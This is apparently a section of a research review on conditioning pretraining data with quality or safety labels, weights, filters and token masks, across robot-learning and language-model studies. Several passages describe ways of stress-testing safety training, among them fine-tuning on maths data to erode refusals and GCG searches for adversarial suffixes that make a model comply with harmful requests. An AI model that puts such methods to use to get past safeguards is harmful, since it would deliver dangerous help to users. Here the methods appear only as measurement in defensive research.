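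The comparison favoured fine-tuning in one respect, because even the shorter fine-tuning run used about 10% of the training budget, while the fine-tuning studies that the paper cites used between 0.1% and 1.6%. However, all the reported runs used fixed training text. The experimenters also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, as in RLHF, but left it out because the results were not competitive with the other fine-tuning methods. RLHF gives feedback on the model's own output, so it might need far less text to change the model's behaviour. The experiment therefore supports using labels early rather than adding the same labels late, but it doesn't show that labelled pretraining is better than a well-tuned RLHF stage.

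## Comparisons of the same methods in robot learning

In the human demonstrations used to train robots, some operators move straight to the object, while others hesitate or take detours. As with text for language models, developers can label the poor demonstrations, give them less weight or delete them. The results are easier to judge than with language models, because an experimenter can count how often the robot finishes its task instead of relying on the classifier that scored the training data.

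Many of these robots run on vision-language-action (VLA) models. A VLA takes camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and a written instruction, and outputs a short series of motor commands. Developers usually start with a network trained on images and text, then train it to copy human operators. Behavioural cloning (BC), the plain form of this copying, weights every time step equally, so it is the counterpart of MLE.

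### Weights, filters and tags on 5,000 demonstrations

Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, compared weighting, filtering and labelling with plain BC on three VLAs: π0.5, SmolVLA and X-VLA. They trained each model on 5,000 demonstrations (about 35 hours) of people remotely operating a simulated robot arm, then fine-tuned it on 354 demonstrations of 24 tabletop tasks, such as putting one object inside another. Each model attempted every task from the same 50 starting layouts, making 1,200 attempts.

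The quality scores came from the simulator, which records where every object is and what the gripper touches. In the main version, a reward rises from 0 to 0.5 as the gripper approaches the object, jumps to 0.6 on contact, and rises to 1 as the object nears its goal. The score for each window of 10 frames (about 0.6 seconds) is the change in this reward, ignoring the jump. A demonstration's score is the share of its windows that show progress. An alternative reward was the sum of the object's progress and the gripper's closeness to it. To check the scores, three people marked the unproductive stretches in 50 demonstrations. The correlation with their judgements was 0.53 for the main version and 0.61 for the alternative, so the scores are informative but rough.

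For weighting, a window with a reward change of Δ gets the weight min(exp(10Δ), 2), which is the AWR formula with β = 0.1, a cap of 2, and Δ in place of the advantage. A window in which the operator hesitates has a weight of 1, so a good window counts at most twice as much. The usual difference is probably smaller, because an average demonstration lasts 25 seconds, and if the reward rose evenly from 0 to 1 over that time, each window would have a weight of about 1.3.

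For filtering, the experimenters kept the best half of the time steps and repeated them to keep the number of training updates the same. For labelling, they divided the data into five equal groups by quality and added a tag to the instruction, from "Quality: 1" to "Quality: 5". They randomly left the tag out of about 19% of examples. During fine-tuning, they used "Quality: 5" for all demonstrations, randomly omitting it at the same rate, and they included this tag when testing the model.

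With the main version of the reward, the success rates included:

| Training on the 5,000 demonstrations | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 8.8% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Plain BC | 57.4% | 5.1% | 25.8% |
| Weights on short windows | 58.1% | 5.6% | above 25.8% |
| Tags on short windows | 54.5% | 5.9% | 25.8% |
| Tags on whole demonstrations | 58.0% | 8.8% | 27.8% |

Tagging whole demonstrations beat plain behavior cloning on all three models, but the gain on π0.5 was tiny. With 1,200 attempts at that success rate, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, and the weighted model succeeded in only one more attempt than the tagged one. The ranking of methods also changed between models. When results are averaged over both rewards and both ways of scoring, filtering came last on π0.5 and tags came first on SmolVLA. On X-VLA, filtering beat tags in all four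 matched comparisons.

Differences between training runs add much more uncertainty. Yan and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with three random seeds per model. Tags on whole demonstrations beat plain BC in six of the nine pairs, tied in one and lost in two. The average gain over plain BC, with the standard deviation across seeds, was 3.9% ± 5.8% for π0.5, 23.4% ± 45.4% for SmolVLA and 5.6% ± 5.4% for X-VLA. The 74% gain for SmolVLA in the table comes from one of its three runs, so the other two must have averaged about 2% below plain BC.

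Some of the benefit may also come from fine-tuning with tags rather than from labelling the 5,000 demonstrations. Adding tag 5 only during fine-tuning and testing raised the success rate of X-VLA trained with plain BC by 1.75 points, compared with 2.08 for the full tagging procedure. The same change raised SmolVLA's success rate by 0.83 points, compared with 3.75 for the full procedure, and lowered π0.5's by 0.33 points.

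The most consistent result was that models trained with tags did better when the tags were kept during fine-tuning. Keeping them raised the average success rate in all six comparisons (three models, each tested with and without the tag) and in 15 of the 18 individual pairs of runs. Every fine-tuning demonstration had the same tag, so the tags gave no information about which demonstrations were better. Yan and colleagues suggest that keeping the familiar input format helps preserve what the model learned about tags. Supplying tag 5 at test time was less reliable, and after fine-tuning with tags, X-VLA did better without the tag at all three seeds.

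The robot and language results also differ on how much movement or text one label should cover. Korbak and colleagues found that control tokens worked better on sentences and lines than on whole documents. For robots, tags on whole demonstrations worked better than tags on short windows in five of six comparisons, although the advantage for π0.5 reversed when the experimenters averaged over three seeds. A tag that changes every fraction of a second may be too noisy to learn from, whereas a sentence is long enough to be clearly polite or rude.

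In the 2023 experiment, RWR and AWR damaged language models. In this study, each weighted model had the same batch size and number of updates as its unweighted counterpart, and weights on short windows slightly improved all three models. This supports the suspicion that batch size caused most of the damage in 2023. The weights in this study were mild, so the result doesn't show that strong weights are safe.

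The experimenters also tried whole-demonstration tags on a real robot arm, with ten tasks and 240 attempts per model. Training on simulated demonstrations before fine-tuning raised π0.5's success rate from 9.6% to 31.7% with plain BC and to 32.5% with tags. That is a difference of two successes, so the test provides practically no evidence that tags help. The test didn't include weighting or filtering.

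### Advantage labels on working robots

A year earlier, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, reported a much clearer win for labels in *π\*0.6*. They trained a VLA to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. Their method, RECAP, adds "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the model's input just before it produces an action.

To assign these labels, the developers train a second network to predict a value that is higher when fewer steps remain until the robot succeeds, and very low for attempts that will fail. An action's advantage depends on how this prediction changes over the next 50 time steps, and is high if the robot gets closer to finishing than expected. Actions with an advantage above a threshold get the positive label. When an operator takes over to correct a mistake, the developers always label the correction positive.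 They drop the label from 30% of training examples to allow classifier-free guidance. The robot then makes new attempts, and the developers label them and train again.

On the espresso and varied laundry tasks, training on the robot's own attempts and on corrections more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The researchers also ran a narrower test, using a starting position from which an earlier model often folded a T-shirt incorrectly and counting a fold as a success only if the collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. This resembles removing an unwanted behaviour from a language model, except that the robot could practise the exact situation in which it failed.

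Amin and colleagues chose labels because they expected AWR to discard or heavily downweight much of the data, which is the effective-sample-size argument. They also rejected policy-gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that earn more reward, because those probabilities are hard to get from a VLA that generates continuous movements. To test their choice on folding T-shirts and shorts, they used AWR and a variant of PPO, a common policy-gradient method, to train models on the same data as the final RECAP model.

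RECAP had by far the highest throughput. AWR reached a reasonable success rate but folded much more slowly. PPO was stable only when the researchers kept its updates very small, and even then it did poorly. AWR and PPO had a slight advantage in this test because some of the data came from robots already trained with RECAP.

However, RECAP started from a better model. The AWR and PPO runs started from π0.6, which was pretrained without advantage labels, while RECAP started from π\*0.6, which was pretrained with them. The paper reports that π\*0.6 was already better after fine-tuning on demonstrations alone, so the gap combines the effects of labelled pretraining and the fine-tuning method. Fine-tuning π\*0.6 with AWR would have separated the two effects.

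The threshold may matter as much as the choice of labels. For most tasks, about 40% of the robot's attempts at the fine-tuning stage counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, the researchers raised the threshold so that only about 10% counted, because the demonstrations were reliable but slow. "Positive" therefore mostly meant "fast", much as the strict toxicity threshold made "good" mean the safest 5% of sentences. A model trained with mild weights would still copy many slow movements, which would fit AWR's decent success rate and low speed.

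Independent checks are limited. *RePO-VLA* (2026) used an open-source reproduction of RECAP on a different robot because, it reports, the official code and checkpoints were not available at submission. Its experiment tested the labelling step on a fixed dataset, without the rounds of practice, and didn't compare labels with AWR.

Amin and colleagues also tried classifier-free guidance, and their results support the earlier worry about exaggerating a label. High guidance strengths pushed movements to the edge of what the model had learned and could make the robot too aggressive. The researchers relied mainly on the threshold and used moderate guidance strengths of about 1.5 to 2.5 where guidance helped.

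### Labels and weights together

In older experiments with simulated agents, labels alone did worse than weights. Kumar and colleagues compared labelled agents with AWR and other reinforcement learning methods on four standard control tasks, with five runs each. An agent labelled with its total reward did about as well as RWR. Labelling each action with its advantage worked better on every task and matched or beat PPO, but did worse than AWR.

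When Kumar and colleagues added exponential weights to the labelled agents, both versions improved substantially, and the one with advantage labels performed about as well as AWR. This didn't surprise them, since the only difference was that the labelled agent also received the advantage as an input. Labels and weights can therefore be combined, but on these tasks the label added little once the agents had weights.

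AWR got much worse as the experimenters kept more old data, because its target stays close to the average behaviour in that data. The labelled agents did better with 100,000 stored steps than with 50,000, although even larger stores hurt them somewhat. This is a point in favour of labels for pretraining, where the corpus is enormous and most of it is ordinary.

Nguyen and colleagues provide stronger evidence for combining the two. Their method groups recorded runs by total reward and samples the better groups more often, which has the same effect as giving them larger weights. On their nine datasets of simulated walking robots, smooth weights helped a labelled network only when combined with the penalty for straying from the data. The penalty was necessary because the experimenters requested an expert's reward even when no run in the data had reached it. Without the penalty, keeping only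 the best 10% of runs lowered the average score from 64.6 to 56.5, a much larger drop than smooth weights caused.

The combination also raised a decision transformer's average from 66.7 to 71.9, with no added penalty. The transformer probably needed the penalty less because its attention layers can ignore an unfamiliar reward request. In maze tasks, weights alone raised the labelled network's average success rate from about 18% to 29%. In the two medium-sized mazes, it went from almost never succeeding to succeeding about a quarter of the time. These figures average only three runs and vary widely, but the change from nearly zero is large enough to take seriously.

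The case for labels looks weaker against a simpler baseline, which copies only the best 10% of runs and uses no labels. This filtering scored 74.0 on the nine walking datasets, according to figures that Nguyen and colleagues took from an earlier paper. Labels alone scored 64.6, and the full combination of labels, weights and penalty scored 76.5. The combination's advantage came from the three datasets made up mostly of poor runs, where it scored 67.0 and filtering scored 59.7. Filtering was slightly ahead on the three datasets that were half expert data.

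### What carries over to language

The evidence that labels and weights can be combined should also apply to language models, because it isn't specific to robots. A developer could label every sentence and give the "good" ones somewhat more weight. The language version wouldn't need the penalty, as long as the developer only asks for labels that are common enough in the corpus.

The results are less informative about preventing unwanted behaviour. A slow demonstration still shows the robot moving towards the goal, and copying mixed-quality demonstrations alone raised π0.5's success rate from 8.8% to 57.4%. An insult, by contrast, is itself the behaviour that the developer wants to prevent. Success rates measure how much a model learns from imperfect data, which is closer to general capability than to toxicity.

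Small errors also tend to matter less in robot actions than in text. In the 2026 study, an action consists of seven joint velocities and a gripper command, and a slightly worse velocity often only makes the movement slower. Mild weights that shift the model towards better movements can therefore be useful even if many poor ones remain. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and one word can turn a civil sentence into an insult. Weighting that leaves a third of the insults in place does not solve the developer's problem.

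Luck can distort robot labels, since a clumsy grasp may happen to hold, but it isn't a problem for toxicity labels. If advantage labels beat total-reward labels in Kumar and colleagues' experiments partly because they are less sensitive to luck, they won't have that benefit when used to label toxicity.

Filtering probably looks better here than it would in language pretraining, because half of 5,000 tabletop demonstrations still contains most of the useful movements, whereas discarding half of a web corpus would remove many facts entirely. The robot dataset is also small, with about 1.9 million time steps compared with 3.3 billion tokens in the 2023 language experiment. π0.5 and X-VLA could already control robots before they were trained with quality tags, so their "pretraining" was more like adding control tokens to a finished language model than training with them from the start. Amin and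 colleagues come closer to language pretraining, with tens of thousands of hours of labelled demonstrations, but they compared labels with AWR only during fine-tuning.

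## Labels and tags in larger pretraining runs

The language models in the 2023 comparison had only 124 million parameters. Google used toxicity labels at a much larger scale in PaLM 2, a language model it released in 2023. *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open pretraining corpus, reports that Google identified toxic text with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, and used control tokens to address toxicity. Google didn't publish the threshold, the unit of text it scored, or enough detail to reproduce the method. PaLM 2 is therefore evidence that a large developer found labels practical, but it provides little evidence of how well they work.

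### Toxicity labels and filtering on equal amounts of text

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at Nvidia published a more informative experiment in the same year, *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023). They trained models with 357 million, 1.3 billion and 8.3 billion parameters on up to 150 million samples of 2,000 tokens, or about 300 billion tokens. Their best method used labels written in ordinary English. They usually added a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post" to the start of samples with a Perspective API toxicity score below 0.1, and a matching sentence about toxic text to those that scored at least 0.5. About 65% of the samples had no label, mostly because their scores fell between these thresholds.

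For the filtered models, the experimenters removed the 4.14% of samples that scored 0.5 or more and put non-toxic samples in their place, so that every model trained on the same number of samples. They then gave each model about 100,000 opening passages from RealToxicityPrompts and measured how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. The 8.3-billion-parameter models had these results:

| Training and prompt | Chance of a toxic continuation | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
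|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.35 | 64.9 |
| Filtered | 0.28 | 64.8 |
| Labelled, no label in the prompt | 0.30 | 65.3 |
| Labelled, "non-toxic" label in the prompt | 0.11 | – |

The labelled model was less toxic than the ordinary one even without a label in the prompt. This fits the theory, because nine in ten toxic samples carried a label, leaving toxic samples as only about 0.6% of the unlabelled text. When the prompt has no label, the model imitates this fairly clean text.

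The much larger drop to 0.11 is harder to interpret because the experimenters didn't give the ordinary model the same sentence, and a model with no special training may also write more politely after "This is a non-toxic post". The training clearly mattered in at least one case. When the share of samples with the non-toxic label rose from 3.8% to 31%, the chance of a toxic continuation after the same kind of prompt fell from 0.25 to 0.14 in the 357-million-parameter model trained on 150 million samples. But in the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 96 million samples, the chance was 0.15 at both shares.

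The labels also had a stricter target than the filter. "Non-toxic" meant a score below 0.1, while the filter kept everything below 0.5. Lowering the filter's threshold to 0.35 reduced the smallest model's chance of a toxic continuation from 0.29 to 0.23, compared with 0.15 for labels. A threshold of 0.1 would have kept only the text that the labels marked as non-toxic, but it would have discarded about 65% of the corpus. Prabhumoye and colleagues avoided very low thresholds because they would have struggled to replace the discarded text. The experiment's best argument for labels is probably that they can set a strict target without discarding text.

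The experiment gives less support to the idea that a model must train on abuse to recognise it. On four tests of detecting offensive text, averaged across the two smaller sizes, the filtered models scored 2.5% higher than the ordinary ones, and the models with English labels scored 1.3% higher. All these scores were fairly close to chance, so the differences may be noise. The experimenters also tried putting the exact toxicity score, to two decimal places, before each sample. This reduced toxicity much less than using two fixed values, possibly because each exact score had fewer examples.

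### A tag that the model learns to avoid

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters and used classifiers to rate the pretraining text for harm from 0 to 5. They rewrote text scored 1 to 3 so that it explained the harmful material in context. They turned text scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into short moral lessons. They also inserted a special tag meaning "potentially unsafe content" only into unsafe text, at random positions equal to 5% of its length.

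Unlike a "bad" token at the start of a segment, this tag can appear anywhere in an unsafe passage. The model learns to predict it as it would any other token. Before the first tag appears, a perfect model would give it a probability of about

0.05 × P(the passage is unsafe | text so far)

The tag has a probability of 4.5% if the text so far makes it 90% likely that the passage is unsafe, and 0.1% if that likelihood is 2%. The language model therefore also works as a harm classifier, and the developer can read the tag's probability at any point without adding a label to the prompt.

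The researchers use this judgement in a decoding method called SafeBeam. Ordinary beam search writes several candidate continuations in parallel and keeps the most probable ones after each token. SafeBeam first discards the half of the candidates that the tag is most likely to follow, and then keeps the most probable of the rest.

The rule always discards half the candidates, however safe or unsafe they are. When the prompt is a question about baking bread, it removes harmless continuations because others have even lower tag probabilities. When every candidate complies with a dangerous request, it still keeps the half with the lowest tag probabilities. The rule also makes generation take more computation, because the model has to process each candidate to find its tag probability.

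### How much the tag contributes

To test the models, Maini and colleagues gave them instruction tuning that included examples of refusing harmful requests. They then fine-tuned them on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Such training has nothing to do with safety, but it can make a model less likely to refuse. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model still complies with afterwards, and the benchmark score is an average over nine tests:

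| Pretraining data | Attack success | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| With rewritten text added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% | – |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| With the tag added | about 8% | – |

The rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons account for 18.8 points of the improvement over raw text, and the last step adds about 12 more. It seems to combine training on tagged text with SafeBeam, so it doesn't isolate the tag's effect. The tagged models were also trained on some tagged harmful completions during instruction tuning, and the other models weren't.

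Most of the 12 points probably come from SafeBeam. A model that perfectly imitated the tagged text would write harmful passages as often as they occur in the training data, with tags scattered through them. Its output becomes safer only if the decoding method uses the tags. The tag could still help ordinary sampling if it made the network represent harmful text more distinctly, but these figures don't test that.

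Maini and colleagues also compared adding tags during pretraining with adding them only during instruction tuning. Attack success was about 8% with tags in pretraining and 30% with tags only in instruction tuning, and they conclude that tags need to be in the pretraining data. But the second model had "standard pretraining", which probably means raw text without the rewritten passages, refusals and lessons. If so, most of the 22-point gap could come from that missing data. Tags in instruction tuning would then have lowered attack success by about 9 points from 38.8%, and tags in pretraining by about 12 points from 20.0%. Tagging during pretraining still looks better, especially in relative terms, but its advantage would be far smaller than 22 points.

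Training only on the safest text raised attack success by 5 points. The researchers think this is because a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument against filtering in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*. They keep the unsafe beginning of a document and have a stronger model rewrite the rest, so that the model being trained practises moving from an unsafe context to a safe continuation. Labels can't provide this practice if the corpus contains few documents that make that shift.

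The benchmark averages are only partly reassuring, because they leave out the tagged model and some of the tests were too hard to reveal a loss. All the models scored 27% to 29% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 18% to 21% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing gives 20%. The paper is also inconsistent about over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). Its introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness, but its results section reports no apparent loss on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics.

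### Starting early or late

Several of the same researchers then tested when to introduce these changes. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. The models trained only on safe text until they switched to a mixture that also contained the rewritten text, the refusals and, in one version of the experiment, tagged unsafe text. The switch came at the start of pretraining or after 20% or 60% of the tokens. A fourth model never switched, which is equivalent to filtering, and the paper reports it as 100%.

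With ordinary sampling, the models that switched at 20% or 60% were the safest right after pretraining, and the filtered model was the least safe. The pattern was similar after instruction tuning. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the model that switched at 20% was the most robust. With SafeBeam, the model that had the tags from the start was the safest at all three stages.

Attacks with optimised suffixes were an exception. The experimenters used GCG, which searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. With SafeBeam, the models that switched at 20% or 60% resisted these attacks significantly better than the other two. With ordinary sampling, the timing made no noticeable difference.

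Earlier switches slightly reduced over-refusal on everyday requests with ordinary sampling but slightly increased it with SafeBeam, although the answers that models did give with SafeBeam were more often helpful. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations separated safe from harmful text best when the model had seen tags from the start, which probably helps explain why SafeBeam worked best with that model.

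The amount of training is a serious confounder, because a model that switches to the new mixture at the start trains on 600 billion tokens of it, while one that switches at 60% trains on 240 billion. Sam and colleagues reply that timing must matter too, because more of the mixture didn't consistently make models safer. This is a reasonable defence of the results with ordinary sampling, where the best models switched in the middle. It doesn't help with most of the SafeBeam results, where the model with the most tagged text was also the safest, as we would expect if only the amount mattered. The error margins cover repeated sampling but apparently not repeated pretraining, so small differences between start times could also be due to chance.

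These results only partly support the idea that models should learn good behaviour from the start. They support adding tags early if the developer will use them during generation, but starting with a period of safe text for ordinary sampling. They also don't test the fresh start hypothesis from the 2023 comparison, because the models that switched late had trained on filtered text until then and had little bad behaviour to forget. A test would need a model trained on raw, untagged text before the switch.

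Switching early didn't hurt capability. The average score over seven benchmarks was 37.2% for the model that switched at the start, 36.7% for the one that switched at 20%, 35.6% for the one that switched at 60%, and 36.1% for the filtered model. The largest difference was on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where the model that switched at the start scored 12.7% and the filtered model scored 6.0%. This suggests that filtering removed facts that the rewritten text preserved. But in the earlier study, training on only the safest text lowered the TriviaQA score only slightly, from 35.2% to 34.6%. The two studies probably tested the models differently, since their scores are so far apart, and the loss of knowledge from filtering remains uncertain.

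### Web addresses as labels

A label can also help a model learn general skills, even if it doesn't rate the text. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the domain name of the source website before each document. Their method, MeCo, does this for the first 90% of training and uses plain documents for the last 10%, so that the model also works without a domain name. They tested it on models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters. The main comparison used 1.6-billion-parameter models and ten tests of knowledge and reasoning:

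| Training | Tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 160 billion | 55.7 |
| Ordinary, with stricter quality filtering | 160 billion | 56.0 |
| Ordinary, with more data | 240 billion | 56.7 |
| MeCo | 160 billion | 56.7 |

MeCo reached the same score as ordinary training with a third less data. This claimed saving is based on a gain of 1.0 point from one run of each method. With 1,000 questions per test, the choice of questions alone gives each average a standard error of about 0.5 points. Results also varied by test, with a gain of 5.2 points on one and a loss of 1.6 on another. But MeCo improved the average at all four model sizes and on all three corpora tested, so the benefit is probably real, though the exact saving of 33% is less certain.

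In the comparison with filtering, the same quality classifier had already selected the corpus, and the filtered run kept the best 70% of it. A second pass might not be expected to add much. The result shows that labels can add something after filtering, and Gao and colleagues don't claim that MeCo generally beats filtering.

The gain did not depend on the meaning of the domain names. Replacing each name with a random string left the average at 56.7. Using short topics written by another language model gave 56.6, and keeping only the ending of the domain, such as "org", gave 56.2. The labels seem to help by marking which documents belong together, as long as the groups are fairly specific.

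Real domain names matter for steering. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's domain name made the MeCo model's samples much less toxic, even though the last 10% of its training had no labels. The same prompt also made an ordinary model's samples less toxic, but by a smaller amount. On CommonsenseQA without worked examples, the MeCo model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the name of a trivia website, 53.6% with 4chan's name, and 54.7% with no name. A developer who wants less toxic text may therefore get part of the benefit from source labels, without scoring any text for toxicity.

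### Why a label helps, and why a model can come to depend on it

Without a label, a model has to work out what kind of document it is reading. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, which proposes a separate input channel for control signals, write the prediction as a sum over possible sources f:

p(next token | text so far) = Σ_f p(next token | text so far, f) × p(f | text so far)

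The first factor is the model's prediction given the source, and the second is the probability it assigns to that source. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.5 in an encyclopaedia and 0.02 on a forum, and the text so far makes the encyclopaedia 90% likely. Without a label, the best prediction is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.452. Early in training, a model that can't yet distinguish the sources might give each a probability of one half and predict 0.26. When the word appears, the training step makes it more likely in both kinds of text. With a label, the step can mainly change the prediction for encyclopaedias, so the model doesn't have to learn both factors at once.

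The same shortcut causes trouble if the label is missing later. A model trained with the label on every document gets little practice at inferring the source. In the example, it might still predict 0.26 instead of 0.452, which raises its loss on that word from 0.79 to 1.35. When Gao and colleagues used domain names throughout training and then tested the model without them, its average score was 50.3, well below the 55.7 from ordinary training. Mixing in 10% plain documents throughout the run raised the average to 56.4, and saving them for the end, as MeCo does, raised it to 56.7.

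Plain documents don't always solve the problem. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied it with artificial languages, where they could control what the labels revealed. Each of five levels of grammar had two possible sets of rules, which gave 32 grammars in total. A label could reveal the choice at the first one, three or all five levels. Half of the labelled models' training sentences had these labels and half had blanks instead. The experimenters then gave each model the start of a sentence, without a label, and checked whether its completion was grammatical:

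| Levels revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% |

With a short prompt, the models trained on detailed labels failed almost completely, even though half of their training sentences had no labels. Their internal activations contained almost no information about which grammar the prompt came from. With a 25-token prompt, they did as well as the unlabelled model or slightly better. The average prediction loss did not reflect these differences. It was about the same for every model when tested without labels, and training with labels lowered it only when the test also supplied them.

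This could be a weakness in the evidence for MeCo. Its main tests put five worked examples before each question, which is enough for a model to infer what kind of text it is in. A model that does well on them could still do worse on a question of a few words. The failure may be milder in practice, though, because natural text is much more varied than 32 grammars, and because Higuchi and colleagues mixed their unlabelled sentences in throughout training instead of saving them for the end.

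Training the model to predict its own labels might reduce this dependence. Conditional training has the model predict its control tokens, most of which come after text that helps to predict them. In MeCo, the domain name comes before any text, so the model has nothing to infer it from. Gao and colleagues left it out of the loss because including it slightly lowered performance. According to Castillo and colleagues, two papers by Fan and colleagues from 2025 and 2026 examine how the type, detail and position of metadata affect learning, and add metadata prediction as a training task. Having the model predict a label after reading the text would directly train the second factor in the formula.

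### The cost of labelling

Domain names take almost no work to obtain, because web corpora usually record them. Labels that depend on what the text says can require a lot of compute. Gao and colleagues needed about 1,500 GPU hours to generate their short topics with an 8-billion-parameter model, roughly as many as pretraining the 1.6-billion-parameter model took. They included the topics only for analysis and don't consider the method practical.

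The harm scores in *Safety Pretraining* have a similar problem at this scale. They combine a small classifier with a 7-billion-parameter language model. As a rule of thumb, reading a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six. Scoring a token with the larger model therefore takes about 14 billion operations, while training the 1.7-billion-parameter model on it takes about 10 billion. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the same scoring would add only about 3% to the training compute. Filtering by the same scores would take just as much compute, so the extra compute matters most when a developer is choosing between content labels and labels that require no scoring, such as domain names.

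## Masking and reweighting individual tokens in larger pretraining runs

A control token describes a whole sentence or document, even if only a few words in it are unwanted. A developer can be more precise by giving each token its own weight:

L = − Σⱼ mⱼ log p_θ(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

With loss masking, mⱼ is 0 for an unwanted token and 1 for every other token. As with whole segments, the model still reads an unwanted token as context for later text but is not trained to predict it. A developer can instead reduce the loss on a token or reverse its sign.

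Suppose a developer wants a model that knows no medicine, and the corpus contains the sentence "He took ibuprofen for the swelling and went back to work." If each of the 11 words is one token and the model gives each a probability of 0.1, the ordinary loss is 25.3. Masking "ibuprofen for the swelling" removes four words from the loss, which falls to 16.1. From other sentences, the model still learns which non-medical words can follow "took". Training barely constrains its predictions inside the masked span, where nearly every plausible next word is also medical.

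The model can still learn some medical information. "Ibuprofen" and "swelling" may help it predict "went back to work", and the loss on those later words changes how it represents the medical words.

Deleting the span prevents this but leaves "He took and went back to work", which teaches the model bad grammar. A developer can avoid that by replacing each token in the span with a placeholder and masking the loss on the placeholders. The model then learns nothing about ibuprofen from the sentence, but it has less context for predicting the rest.

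### Medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford compared masking to using placeholders. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. These models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to keep them from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology, a closely related subject.

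The researchers labelled medical tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They applied it to Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and had other language models describe the features and pick out the medical ones, which left 600. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with any activity on a medical feature, so that it could cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

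Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. It reads the text in both directions, because the words after "virus" may show that the text is about computers. On web text, its F1 score was 0.894 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect).

A separate document-level classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token. A document filter therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still misses some medical text.

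### How much medicine the models lost

Rathi and Radford measured the effect as a compute slowdown, which compares the training compute of a filtered model with that of an unfiltered model that predicts medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the slowdown was about 30-fold.

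The exact figure of 7,000 is uncertain because it seems to extend the trend beyond the tested range. Larger models in this series also train on more text, so compute grows with roughly the square of model size. Reducing the compute of the 1.8-billion-parameter model 7,000-fold would therefore give a model with about 22 million parameters, but the smallest in the series had 61 million. The difference between the two methods is still large enough that it is probably real.

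Comparing models by their loss on medical text also favours token filtering, because the masks act directly on that loss. The researchers therefore tested the 1.8-billion-parameter models with questions, and the filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. In free answers to health questions, token filtering made correct responses about 10 times rarer according to the paper's text, or up to 20 times according to a figure caption. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with placeholders described a cold as "a lack of heat", so it seems to have lacked the knowledge rather than just avoided using it.

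Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no noticeable effect on other nonmedical subjects. The researchers also filtered between 3% and 50% of the tokens for models with 521 million parameters. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering consistently harmed biology performance less than document filtering did.

### Errors in the labels

Even the best token classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels 11% of the time. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped more labels, filtering became less effective, and the first few extra errors did the most harm. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by masking more aggressively, which removes a larger share of the medical text than of other text. Larger models can then learn the other subjects from what remains, but the stricter filter still worsens performance on all subjects.

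The labels can be fairly coarse. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents still learned to pick out individual medical tokens, and filtering with them was only slightly less effective. Delaying the masks until 40% of the way through training did more harm, making them about ten times less effective.

### Reversing the loss on medical text

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the comparison between token and document filtering and added a reversed loss. They removed the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of the corpus. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that raised the loss on documents from the most medical 5%. For models with about 1 billion parameters, the changes in loss relative to an unfiltered model were:

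| Training | General text | Biology questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Token filtering with placeholders | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| Document filtering and reversed loss | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

For the same share of tokens filtered, token filtering removed more medical knowledge than document filtering, but it also did more than twice as much damage to biology knowledge. This is consistent with the earlier result, because a document filter strict enough to remove as much medical knowledge might have damaged biology knowledge even more. The reversed loss had the best ratio of medical to biological damage.

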